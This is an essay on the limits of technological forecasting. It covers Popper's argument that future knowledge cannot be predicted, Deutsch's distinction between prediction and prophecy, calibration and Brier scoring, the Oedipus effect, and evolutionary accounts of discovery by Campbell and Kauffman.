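# Forecasting technology when knowledge grows without bound

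## The question, and the kinds of forecast it concerns

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines and techniques people will have, when they will have them and how well they will work. Governments use it to plan power grids and armies, and companies use it to decide what to build. An old difficulty is that technology depends on knowledge, and some of the knowledge that will shape the next fifty years does not exist yet. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) and the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, both concluded that this makes certain forecasts impossible in principle, however much data the forecaster has.

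Deutsch often uses energy as an example. Talking to Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, he imagined somebody in 1900 trying to forecast how people would produce energy over the next century. Physicists had discovered radioactivity only four years earlier, and nobody knew how to get useful power from it. A nuclear reactor depends on the neutron, which James Chadwick identified in 1932, and on the splitting of uranium, which chemists in Berlin detected in 1938. Anyone who had good reasons to write in 1900 that power stations would split uranium with neutrons would already have made the discovery, so the claim would no longer have been a forecast.

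Deutsch then supposed that someone had told the forecaster, by magic, that nuclear power was coming. The forecaster might sensibly have concluded that people would burn less coal and oil, and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. That would have been wrong, and Deutsch's explanation is that an environmental movement later stigmatized nuclear energy. How much blame the movement deserves is debatable, since cost surely mattered too. His point is that the forecaster's missing knowledge includes political and moral ideas as well as physics, and mistaken ideas as well as true ones.

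Still, a forecaster in 1900 could have made some correct predictions without knowing any nuclear physics. They could have predicted that within sixty years somebody would generate electricity in a way nobody had yet thought of, and that no power station would ever give out more energy than goes into it. The question is which kinds of forecast the growth of knowledge makes impossible, which kinds can still be made, and why.

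### Conjecture, criticism and fallibilism

Popper held that knowledge grows from problems rather than from piles of observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his scheme in four terms:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is a problem, TT is a tentative theory meant to solve it, EE is the attempt to eliminate errors by argument and experiment, and P₂ is the new problem that emerges from this criticism. The step from P₁ to TT is a guess. Popper agreed with Einstein that no logical path leads to the general laws of science, so a forecaster has no procedure for deriving future theories.

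The history of gravity, which Deutsch discussed with Naval (2023) in *David Deutsch*, illustrates the scheme. Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses but could not say why, which bothered Galileo so much that he rejected the idea. Newton solved the problem with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, which allows ellipses as well as circles. But this force acted instantly across any distance, and nobody could explain what that meant. Nor was it clear why a universe that had lasted forever had not collapsed under its own gravity. Einstein's general theory of relativity resolved these difficulties by replacing the force with curved space-time. Deutsch describes Newton's theory as containing the problems that Einstein's theory solved. A forecaster living before Newton would therefore not have known even the questions that Einstein answered.

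This picture goes with fallibilism, a term from the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Its basic idea, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that no belief is so well supported that it could not be false. Popper's reason for it is partly logical. A law of nature covers every case, including those nobody has examined, so no number of successes proves it, but a single genuine exception refutes it. There is also a reason from physics. *Book Review*, a summary of Deutsch's ideas on the forum LessWrong, points out that the two best current theories, general relativity and quantum mechanics, are incompatible, so at least one of them must be wrong somewhere.

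Fallibilism allows that people know things, but it rules out declaring any theory final. Einstein's theory kept a good deal of Newton's, including the Sun's role in guiding the planets. Deutsch argued in Nautilus' *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013) that the very idea of an error implies a truth to be wrong about. The science writer John Horgan objects to the denial of final truth, calling it quasi-postmodern in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, though he postpones the argument.

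### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch holds that some statements about the future are better than others, even though any theory may turn out false. He uses "prediction" to mean a conclusion about the future drawn from a tested theory and stated conditions, and "prophecy" to mean an unconditional claim about a future that depends on knowledge nobody yet has.

Astronomers predict the orbit of Mars from the theory of gravity, assuming that nothing interferes. Deutsch told Walker that people might interfere one day, if they learned how to move a planet and found a reason to do it. That would take an extreme change in the human condition, which explains why astronomers can ignore the possibility for now. But according to the best available theories, people are already altering the Earth's atmosphere and will alter it more, so a forecast of the atmosphere that leaves out what people will learn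 and decide is much less justified than a forecast of Mars's orbit.

Deutsch applies the rule to himself. Walker reminded him of a passage in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) about humans becoming immortal within a few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that "humans will solve this within X years" is a prophecy, and that if he had written that, he should not have. He would defend only the narrower claim that no known law of physics or biology sets a fixed limit on human lifespan.

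The line is not always so easy to draw. In the same conversation, Deutsch praised *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, a book that forecast the collapse of the Soviet state, because its author had explained why the system could not last. The forecast put a date on the fate of a whole society, whose course surely depended on ideas people had not had yet. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Deutsch's definition does not settle whether the book contained a prophecy that happened to be nearly right, or whether a good explanation can sometimes support a rough date.

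Deutsch's most disputed claim is that no good explanation can predict an outcome, or even its probability, where new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events (quoted in Zender, *The Unknowable Future*). Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* reproduces a passage in which Deutsch explains why by comparing the future of civilization with Russian roulette. A player cannot know whether the gun will fire, but does know the possible outcomes and the chance of each. With the future of civilization, the possible outcomes are themselves unknown, "let alone their probabilities." Deutsch does accept odds where an understood physical process produces them. For example, astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years. He does not accept the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential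 catastrophe within a century.

Deutsch gave a talk along these lines in Oxford in 2011, and it drew sharp replies in a LessWrong discussion, *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*. A member of the audience argued that a forced bet on any claim reveals the probability a person assigns to it. The person chooses which side to bet on, with one payout if the claim is true and another if it is false. At some ratio of payouts they will switch sides, and the probability follows from that ratio. Someone who has no preference between winning $30 if the claim is true and $10 if it is false is treating it as 25 percent likely, because 0.25 × 30 equals 0.75 × 10.

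The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that you can always get someone to give a number. Deutsch doubts that the number has anything to do with the world. The bet also needs a claim to bet on, and in 1900 nobody could have offered one on the fission of uranium. Another participant had a better answer to that part of the problem, which was that forecasters can set aside some probability for "a technological solution that does away with problem X" without saying what the solution is. They then need a basis for choosing that probability, and the obvious candidate is past experience with similar problems, which may or may not be a good guide.

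### Two assumptions that people confuse

Forecasters make two mistakes about knowledge, which critics often treat as one. The first is the fixed-knowledge assumption, that no relevant new knowledge will appear before the forecast date. Forecasters rarely state this assumption, and many would deny it, but they make it whenever they predict the future from present techniques alone. The second is the much more sweeping idea of completable knowledge, that science or technology has an end state in which everything important is known or built.

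A person can expect knowledge to stay fixed for a few generations without believing that it has a limit, and can believe in a limit without expecting knowledge to stay fixed. Deutsch gave Walker the example of an empire that will last 400 years and hardly change. Someone living at the 200-year mark who expects their great-great-grandchildren to suffer from the same diseases will be right. They are assuming only that knowledge will stay fixed for a few generations, which leaves open whether medicine could ever be finished. Conversely, a physicist may believe that a final theory exists and still expect a century of surprises on the way to it.

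The two assumptions therefore need different arguments against them. The fixed-knowledge assumption becomes riskier the further ahead a forecast looks. It is harmless in a forecast of next week's electricity demand but reckless in one for 2100. The claim that knowledge can be completed is about all of time, and fallibilism bears on it directly, because a community that had completed its knowledge would have no infallible way of telling that it had. But fallibilism does not prove that knowledge is endless. Deutsch conceded to Naval that there could be a brick wall somewhere in the universe of ideas. He objects that nobody has explained why there should be one, or why it should be in one place rather than another.

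### Content, arrival, rate and limit

The forecaster of 1900 could have made four quite different sorts of statement about energy.

A content forecast is a prediction of what a future discovery or invention will be, or how it will work, such as "power stations will split uranium with neutrons." Popper and Deutsch's case is strongest against this kind of forecast, because anyone who can state a discovery's content in full already has that knowledge.

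An arrival forecast says whether or when a stated capability will exist and leaves the method open, as in "By 1960 some station will make electricity without burning fuel or using wind or water." One reply to Deutsch in *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* uses a chess analogy that suits such forecasts. Anyone can foresee that a strong chess program will win, even though nobody weaker than the program can foresee its moves. So people can sometimes predict a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. But chess has fixed rules and three possible results, and strong programs have long records of winning, so in these respects a chess game is more like Russian roulette than like the future of civilization.

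A rate forecast extends the past trend of a measured quantity, such as a cost or a test score. In 1900, someone might have forecast that the price of a unit of electricity would keep falling as fast as it had in the 1890s. The forecaster doesn't have to name the improvements that will keep the price falling, but the forecast depends on people continuing to make them.

A limit forecast is a claim that something will never happen because a known law of nature forbids it. Popper observed that the law of conservation of energy amounts to saying that there is no perpetual motion machine. A forecaster in 1900 could therefore safely predict that no power station would ever be one, and that prediction covered nuclear power stations too. The forecast is safe only as long as the law stands, and a fallibilist expects no stronger guarantee.

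Some claims look like limit forecasts but rest on the fixed-knowledge assumption rather than a physical law. For example, an engineer in 1900 might have said that a kilogram of fuel could never yield much more heat than a kilogram of good coal. That claim would have been based only on the fuels then in use. A kilogram of uranium, when fully fissioned, yields a few million times as much heat.

Real forecasts also mix the kinds. "Magnetic fusion reactors will supply the grid by 2050" combines a content forecast with an arrival forecast, and the arrival forecast could be right even if the content forecast is wrong.

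### What "reliable" means

A single claim is reliable if it follows from a tested theory and stated conditions. The classic success is the prediction of Neptune. Uranus was straying from its expected path, so John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's theory was right and calculated where an unseen planet must be to pull Uranus off course. In 1846 Johann Galle found one there. Le Verrier later used the same reasoning to explain a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit, and inferred another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein accounted for the irregularity in 1915 with his new theory of gravity.

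Both claims did well by this standard, yet one was false, so this sort of reliability doesn't guarantee truth. The word "tested" is also less clear than one would like. The philosopher Imre Lakatos asked what would have happened if Galle had seen nothing, and answered that astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or some hidden dust before they blamed Newton's theory. They did much the same with Mercury, and kept the theory for decades.

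Most forecasts about technology are judgments with a probability attached, rather than conclusions from a tested theory. A single forecast of this kind can hardly be checked, because an event given a 70 percent chance may fail to happen even if the 70 percent was right. A long run of forecasts is easier to judge. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance happen.

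The usual summary of such a record is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. In its common form, for questions with a yes or no answer, it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer the same five questions, and four of the five events happen.

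| Event | Happened? | Ana's probability | Ana's squared error | Ben's probability | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 5 | No | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.16 | | 0.04 |

Ana's record is perfectly calibrated because she said 80 percent five times and 80 percent of the events happened. Ben still has the better score because he also distinguished the event that didn't happen from those that did. A third forecaster who was certain that all five would happen would have scored 0.20, worse than Ana, since the one miss adds a full point before averaging. Both calibration and discrimination therefore improve a Brier score, and misplaced certainty worsens it heavily.

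Five questions are far too few to establish anything. If each event had had a 50 percent chance, exactly four of the five would still have happened about 16 percent of the time, and Ana would have looked just as good. Judging a forecaster takes at least dozens of forecasts, on questions that are fixed in advance and have clear answers.

Calibration offers a way to test Deutsch's claim about probability, at least for questions that people can write down beforehand. He was not responding to evidence of that kind, and when Walker asked whether he knew the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, he said no. But a good forecasting record covers only questions like the ones in it. New discoveries usually have little time to affect battery prices over three months, so a good score on those forecasts is weak evidence about the forecaster's view of energy in 2080.

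## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

A good record on three-month forecasts doesn't show what anyone can know about 2080. Popper thought that logic could settle part of that question without forecasting records. He argued against historicism, his name for the view that social science should predict the course of history by finding its laws or trends. He had his main arguments by 1935, but he later admitted that they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he wrote that he had since refuted it "for strictly logical reasons."

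Popper once believed in historical laws himself. He recalled his time as a young communist in an interview that Vaden Masrani, a critic of long-range forecasting, reproduces in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. The communists taught that socialism was inevitable, so anyone who resisted it only added to the deaths along the way, and anyone who hated violence had a duty to help. Popper called this argument a trap, and it works only on people who think somebody knows what will happen.

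### Five steps and a restriction

Popper condensed his refutation into five statements, which run roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science that would do for societies what theoretical physics does for planets.
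5. Therefore historicism, which aims at such a science, collapses.

Popper's first statement, that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, hardly needs defending. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of antibiotics, which changed history in ways nobody could have foreseen. The argument depends almost entirely on the second statement, that we cannot predict how knowledge will grow. Popper found it convincing as it stood, because if knowledge really does grow, then "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow."

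Popper immediately limited his conclusion. Economists can still predict what will happen under certain conditions, for example that the price of coffee will rise if a frost destroys half the crop and nothing else changes. Popper claimed only that people cannot predict historical developments to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. This leaves room for a good deal of social science, including the work of the historian Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of how societies rise and decline and tests them on historical data. Turchin describes his predictions as a way of finding out which models are wrong and, like Popper, distinguishes them from prophecy.

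McDonough notices that Popper writes of "human knowledge" in the first statement but of "scientific knowledge" in the second. He concludes that the argument works against Marx, who claimed to have found scientific laws of history, but not against Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*, who relied on an intuitive feeling for destiny. This is correct, but the fact that a proof about scientific methods doesn't apply to Spengler is no reason to trust his intuition.

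### The machine that finishes too late

Popper did not regard the short version of his second statement as a proof. He gave the full argument in *The Open Universe*, which he had more or less finished by 1962 but published only in 1982. There he set out to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Suppose that the predictor is a machine that follows fixed rules without error, has the correct laws of nature, and can use unlimited paper. At noon, an operator asks it what it will have printed by one o'clock.

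Like any predictor, the machine has to start from a description of the current state of what it is predicting, which here is itself. Writing that description takes time, and the machine changes while it writes. Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, has the same problem, since he spends a year writing about the first day of his life.

Even if the operator supplies the description, the machine still has to work out what it will do between noon and one, and it will spend that hour working on this question. It therefore has to follow its own calculation step by step, and it can get the result of each step only by carrying it out. By the time it reaches the line that it prints at one o'clock, it is already one o'clock. Popper calls the machine's answer a retrodiction, a statement about something that has already happened.

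A natural reply is that the machine might find a short cut and simulate itself at double speed. The engineer Alexandros Syrakos works out what would follow (Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*). After t seconds, the machine would hold a complete description of its own state at 2t. But its state at 2t would include a complete description of its state at 4t, which would include one of its state at 8t, and so on:

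t → 2t → 4t → 8t → … → 2ⁿt

The machine could compute its entire future in five seconds. Syrakos calls this impossible because a finite memory cannot hold infinite information. This reasoning is slightly hasty. A machine with N bits of memory has at most 2ᴺ possible states, so if nothing disturbs it, its future must eventually repeat and does not contain infinite information. His argument about storage is safer. One bit can record the value of only one other bit, so a full record of the machine's N bits would fill its whole memory. If the machine needs s bits for anything else, only N − s remain for describing itself.

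The argument applies to a predicting machine of any size, including one made of separate parts. Scientists who read one another's papers and forecasters who react to one another's forecasts together make up one large predictor, so Popper concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. He credited the technique of the proof to Alan Turing, who had described it to him in about 1950. Popper's result is clearly related to Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop.

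Popper's proof has convinced people who reject much of his philosophy. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, disagreed completely with Popper about free will but thought it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. McDonough traces this claim about calculators to Popper's belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock. That seems backwards, because the machine in the proof is a perfect clock and still cannot predict its own future.

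The machine cannot produce a complete account of its future results ahead of time, but it can correctly predict some of them. For example, a one-line program can correctly print that it will stop at the end of this sentence. Similarly, Popper's proof allows someone who has finished the crossword by nine every morning for a year to predict that she will finish tomorrow's by nine, although she doesn't yet know any of the answers.

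Masrani, who defends the proof, made a prediction of this sort in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, part of a debate with Brett Hall, another follower of Popper. Masrani predicted that Hall would either rebut his argument or publicly change his mind. Hall would need new ideas to do either, but Masrani could make the prediction without knowing what they would be.

### When the forecast becomes public

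A prediction about people is also a new piece of knowledge, and they may act on it. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the prophecy that led Oedipus's father to abandon him as a baby and so helped bring about the murder it foretold. McDonough gives the example of Marx: once he had published his account of how capitalism would destroy itself, capitalists could read it and change their practices to prevent a revolution.

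In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher Jenann Ismael describes a simple device with the same effect. It is a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red when told it will flash green, and green when told it will flash red. Nobody can announce a correct prediction to this box, however much they know about it.

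Syrakos argues that the system itself is entirely predictable and that the fault lies in the instructions. Anyone who has studied the wiring can say exactly what the box will do in response to either message, as long as they don't have to send their own prediction as the message. He compares the task to an algebra problem. If a quantity x is always one larger than the announced prediction p, so that x = 1 + p, then no prediction can be right, because p = 1 + p has no solution.

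Publishing a forecast does not always make it wrong. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster can in principle allow for the effect of publication, provided that voters respond smoothly to the published figure. Suppose that a candidate's supporters stay at home when she looks safe, so that a published forecast of x percent gives her 60 − 0.2x percent of the vote. A forecast of 60 percent would be wrong, because she would then get 48, but a forecast of 50 percent would be correct. The Oedipus effect therefore makes predicting people's behaviour harder but not impossible, and this part of Popper's case is weaker than the proof about the machine.

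### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a much shorter argument for Popper's second statement in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel in the future, because he has just invented it.

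MacIntyre's argument concerns what a person must already know to state a forecast, and it needs no assumptions about machines, memory or time. It also covers political and moral ideas as easily as scientific ones, which corrects the slip McDonough found.

Popper considered some ways around the difficulty. One is to predict a new theory without understanding it, by predicting the shapes of the letters its author will write. But a forecaster who could do this could write down the same letters today, and the theory would already exist on paper. Another is to predict which existing theories scientists will accept. A forecaster could state this prediction, but publishing it might change what scientists accept. The forecaster could keep it secret, but for how long would depend on what the forecaster learns later.

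The wheel example is persuasive partly because a wheel is so simple that describing one is very nearly the same as knowing how to make one. By contrast, somebody could describe the general idea of a jet engine decades before anyone knew which alloys would survive the heat. MacIntyre's argument therefore applies less to forecasts that include less of what the inventor has to know.

### Is the argument true by definition?

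David Gordon argues in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* that Popper's conclusion follows from the way he uses words. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have and that nobody has now, then by definition nobody has it now. Gordon imagines a professor who warns his class that they will not know some of the answers in an exam, because they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions, and Popper's argument likewise doesn't show that people will ever learn anything new.

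Gordon is right about this, and Popper partly concedes it by beginning his claim with "if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge." "Strictly logical reasons" was an overstatement, because Popper's argument also needs one fact about the world, that things nobody knows today will influence the course of history. But this does limited damage to the argument, since the past provides plenty of evidence for that fact and Gordon himself would bet on it.

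A 2004 article in *Synthese* defended Popper's argument against some of its critics, but concluded that it rests on a weak form of historicism. The argument seems to assume that knowledge will keep growing and changing events. That is itself a generalization about the course of history, and people believe it because of what has happened so far. Popper could rightly reply that it is far vaguer than anything Marx predicted, but it is still a forecast.

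Gordon's point about definitions raises another problem, because a follower of Popper can always answer a successful forecast of a discovery by saying that the forecaster must have had the knowledge already. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev correctly forecast something that chemists would later learn. In 1871, he described an element that nobody had found, with an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Clemens Winkler discovered germanium in 1886, and its properties were very close to those figures.

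Popper could fairly call Mendeleev's prediction of germanium an ordinary prediction from a theory, because Mendeleev already had the periodic table. Still, the example shows that "nobody can predict future knowledge" is too broad. People can sometimes predict what they will find when an existing theory implies where to look. But Mendeleev could not have predicted from the periodic table that the first transistor, built in 1947, would use germanium.

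### From unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history

The move from the second of Popper's five statements to the third also needs scrutiny. In *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* (1978), the philosopher Peter Urbach argued that none is. Alexander Rosenberg returned to the subject in *Scientific Innovation and the Limits of Social Prediction* (1993). The practical question, as his title suggests, is how much an inability to predict innovations would limit predictions about society.

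How much new knowledge affects a prediction depends on what is being predicted. Everyone who will be 40 in 2060 was born by the end of 2020, so a demographer can estimate how many 40-year-olds a country will have that year without predicting most of the discoveries made before then. Medicine and migration could change the figure, but it would take something extraordinary to double it. It is much harder to predict how those people will heat their homes, because new knowledge influences heating far more than it influences the number of 40-year-olds. Popper's restriction allows for this difference in degree and his third statement does not, so the restriction better describes what he established.

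Gordon makes a similar point about Marxism. Even if Popper showed that nobody can know everything important about the future, people might still be able to know that capitalism is doomed. Gordon doesn't believe this, but he sees no contradiction in it.

There is no contradiction in this position, but a Marxist who holds it must show that capitalism will collapse whatever people learn in the meantime, including whatever they learn about preventing its collapse. It is hard to see how a Marxist could meet this requirement, though a demographer can meet a similar one, at least roughly, because no discovery will increase the number of people born in 2020. The same requirement is a useful test for forecasts about technology.

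### Which forecasts the argument rules out

Even for forecasts of content, the proof about the machine applies only to predictors that are part of what they predict. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) distinguish a predictor inside the universe from an observer outside it, who could in principle predict everything in a deterministic world. Syrakos agrees that predicting a separate system is a well-defined task, though often a very difficult one.

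Real forecasters can be outsiders in a more limited sense. Commodore Matthew Perry's American expedition brought a working model railway to Japan in 1854, and Japan opened its first railway in 1872. An American engineer on the expedition could have forecast in some detail what Japanese engineers would know about steam locomotives by 1874. That would have been a forecast of Japan's future knowledge, but the knowledge already existed elsewhere and only had to spread.

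Although no forecaster is outside humanity as a whole, the staff of a laboratory with an unpublished result temporarily know something that the rest of humanity doesn't. They may therefore be able to make content forecasts that no one else could.

MacIntyre's argument would apply to an outsider who tried to forecast a discovery that was new to everybody. Suppose that beings on another planet simulated the Earth in perfect detail and read off the physics of the year 2200. Popper's proof would not rule this out, since they would not be simulating themselves. But once they understood the result, they would have the physics, having discovered it by simulating the people who were going to discover it.

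Ismael argues that predictors inside the world are also at a disadvantage because, however much information they gather, they can never rule out an influence that hasn't reached them yet. Light takes about eight minutes to arrive from the Sun, so an event there now could affect the Earth in eight minutes, and no signal could warn us sooner. This matters for the theory of determinism, but it adds little to the difficulty of forecasting battery technology.

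Arrival forecasts do not specify how a technology will work, so neither Popper's proof nor MacIntyre's argument rules them out. Gordon mentions people who predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one. He sets this example aside because he thinks he has a more direct refutation, but the example is arguably the more damaging reply, since many technology forecasts are like it. Such forecasts are not necessarily reliable, however. For each one that succeeded, people may have made many that failed, and we cannot determine the proportion by logic.

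It also matters whether an arrival forecast includes a date. Syrakos imagines an outsider simulating a person to learn whether they will ever find a general solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. He supposes for the sake of argument that the person is a deterministic machine and immortal. If they have not found the solution after 50 simulated years, the outsider can run the simulation for 100 years, and then for 1,000. The solution may turn up at any point, but simulation alone can never establish that it won't. A forecast with a date avoids this problem because the outsider knows when to stop.

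A forecaster who says that something will never happen needs other support, such as a law of nature. That support would make the claim a limit forecast. Popper's proof does not count against limit forecasts, because they rest on laws that physicists already know.

Popper's argument doesn't rule out rate forecasts either, because they don't describe future inventions. He did object to many forecasts of this kind, but in a different part of his work.

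### Laws and trends

Popper distinguished laws from trends. A law holds wherever its conditions hold, while a trend is a pattern in past data that lasts only as long as its causes last. Astronomers expect Halley's Comet to return in 2061 because they know the law of gravity and the comet's present orbit. They would expect this even if nobody had seen it return before.

Suppose a baby weighs 3.5 kilograms at birth and doubles in weight in five months. If the child's weight kept doubling every five months, it would reach about 14 tonnes by the fifth birthday. The early measurements may be accurate, but growth at that rate comes to an end, and people know this because they have seen other children grow up.

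Popper pointed out that the evolution of life on Earth, or of human society, has happened only once, so there are no other cases to compare it with. The blog Farnam Street contrasts this with the claim that ceramic cups break when they fall more than two feet, which you can test by dropping another cup. Nobody can rerun the Industrial Revolution to test whether its pattern of growth was a law.

Popper said the central mistake of historicism was to treat trends as laws, forgetting that they depend on conditions. He argued that historicists cannot imagine their favorite trend stopping, and wrote, "The poverty of historicism, we might say, is a poverty of imagination." He did not deny that trends exist or that some last a long time.

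This distinction gives people a reason to question a rate forecast even if no new knowledge appears, which the proof about the machine cannot do. A falling price may stop falling because a war closes a trade route, or because labor becomes most of the remaining cost. New knowledge may also keep a trend going. Moore's law, the rough doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, is a trend despite its name. It lasted for decades because engineers kept finding ways to make transistors smaller, and because chip companies treated the trend as a target and planned their spending around it.

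Masrani uses the distinction to defend climate forecasts, which he says rest on laws, and to criticize long-range forecasts about humanity, which he says rest on trends. But climate forecasts involve both. Physical laws govern how much a given amount of carbon dioxide warms the planet, while the amount people will emit by 2100 depends on their politics and technology. Climate scientists therefore usually calculate the warming for several possible levels of emissions. Each result is a prediction in Popper's sense, conditional on a level of emissions, and the scientists leave open which level will occur.

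A forecaster can try to treat a technological trend in the same way, by asking what has caused it and whether those causes will last. But the forecaster cannot tell from Popper's distinction how long they will last, or whether extending the trend another five years is a worse guess than the alternatives. For most technologies, one of the causes is a steady supply of new ideas, so the trend's future depends partly on ideas that nobody has had yet.

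## Evolution, and possibilities that cannot be listed in advance

Popper compared the growth of knowledge to the evolution of species, and thought that his scheme of guessing and eliminating errors applied to everything from the amoeba to Einstein. The American psychologist Donald Campbell (1916–1996) developed this comparison into a general theory and named it "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*. If Campbell was right, discoveries are hard to forecast partly because the discoverers cannot foresee them.

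### Blind variation and selective retention

In Campbell's theory of blind variation and selective retention, some process produces variants, a test removes most of them, and the survivors become the starting point for the next round. In biology, mutation produces the variants, the environment tests them, and reproduction preserves the survivors. In science, people make guesses, test them by experiment, and teach the ones that pass to their students.

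"Blind" here means that variants do not appear because they are going to succeed. In *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Without Miracles*, Gary Cziko gives the example of a thief who has stolen a bank card and needs its four-digit PIN. The thief can try all 10,000 numbers in order. This search is not random, but it is blind because a wrong number gives no clue to the right one. A farmer looking for the best amount of fertilizer can learn from each trial. If more fertilizer produces a bigger crop, the farmer adds still more until the yield starts to drop.

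Scientists look more like the farmer than the thief. In *Where Guesses Come From*, Stein and Lipton (1989) argue against Campbell that if conjectures were really random, it would be a miracle that astronomers usually guess about asteroids rather than steroids. A chemist puzzled by one compound starts from what she knows about similar compounds.

Campbell replied that this guidance is itself knowledge, which people gained through earlier trial and error. It narrows the search, but people still have to guess within what remains. He applied this to the Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in the 1950s to prove theorems of logic. It followed rules of thumb instead of trying every possible sequence of steps. In a passage discussed in *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?*, Campbell classed such rules as knowledge people already had, and insisted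 that beyond them "the new discoveries must be produced by a blind generation of alternatives."

Stein and Lipton add that people underestimate how much guessing goes on because they rarely see the failures. They use an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a swindler writes to 1,024 gamblers before a game, telling half of them that one team will win and the other half that it will lose. He then drops everyone who got the wrong prediction and repeats the trick with the rest. After five games, 32 people have received five correct predictions, and they know nothing about the other 992. Similarly, people who see a published theory may not see the dozens that were abandoned.

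Campbell's reply is too flexible, because his followers can answer any example of a guided guess by attributing the guidance to blind trials in the past. Cziko admits that the theory may be true by definition when Campbell states it too loosely, and he finds cases that don't fit the strict version. A locksmith can push a blank key into a lock, look at the marks and file a key that works, without trying any others. But the locksmith is copying information already in the lock. Cziko thinks Campbell goes too far in applying the theory to cases like this, but is right about knowledge that is new to everybody.

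The dispute was still unresolved when Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggested describing each idea by three quantities: how likely its author was to think of it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the author knew about its usefulness beforehand. The last matters most for forecasting, because a forecaster could in principle have known whatever the author knew. Mendeleev's description of germanium, for example, was far from blind because he knew a good deal beforehand about how useful it would be.

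### The swim bladder

The transistor gave germanium a use that Mendeleev could not have foreseen. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman thinks that nobody can list such uses in advance, and that this makes both evolution and technology unpredictable. He developed the argument with the mathematicians Longo and Montévil in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012).

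Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, a sac that lets a fish hover at one depth without effort. Biologists now think that lungs came first, although Darwin believed that lungs had evolved from swim bladders. In their account, water got into the lungs of some fish, and the resulting mix of air and water affected how well the fish floated. Floating had been a side effect of having lungs, and it became a function. Biologists call a feature that is ready for a new use in this way a preadaptation.

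Longo and colleagues argue that nobody could name all the preadaptations that might appear in the next three million years, even just in humans. Nobody can name all the environments in which our descendants will live, know which features of the body will matter there, or tell when the list is complete. Each new organ also creates further possibilities. For example, a worm might evolve to live only in swim bladders, which no worm could do before swim bladders existed.

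Physicists can usually list a system's possible states in advance. Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, gives the example of seven billiard balls on a table. A physicist can state every combination of positions and momenta the balls could have, which is called their phase space. Newton's laws, the edges of the table and the starting conditions then determine one path through that space. But in evolution the variables that matter are functions, such as breathing, floating and hearing, and new ones keep appearing. If biologists cannot state the variables, they cannot write the equations of motion, so Kauffman concludes that no law entails the course of evolution.

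The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Statisticians call the list of possible outcomes a sample space, and Deutsch rejected odds on the future of civilization because it lacks one. Longo and colleagues point out that physicists can handle even a gas with an unknown number of particles, because they know which kinds of particle might appear and how likely each is, whereas biologists have no such list of future organs.

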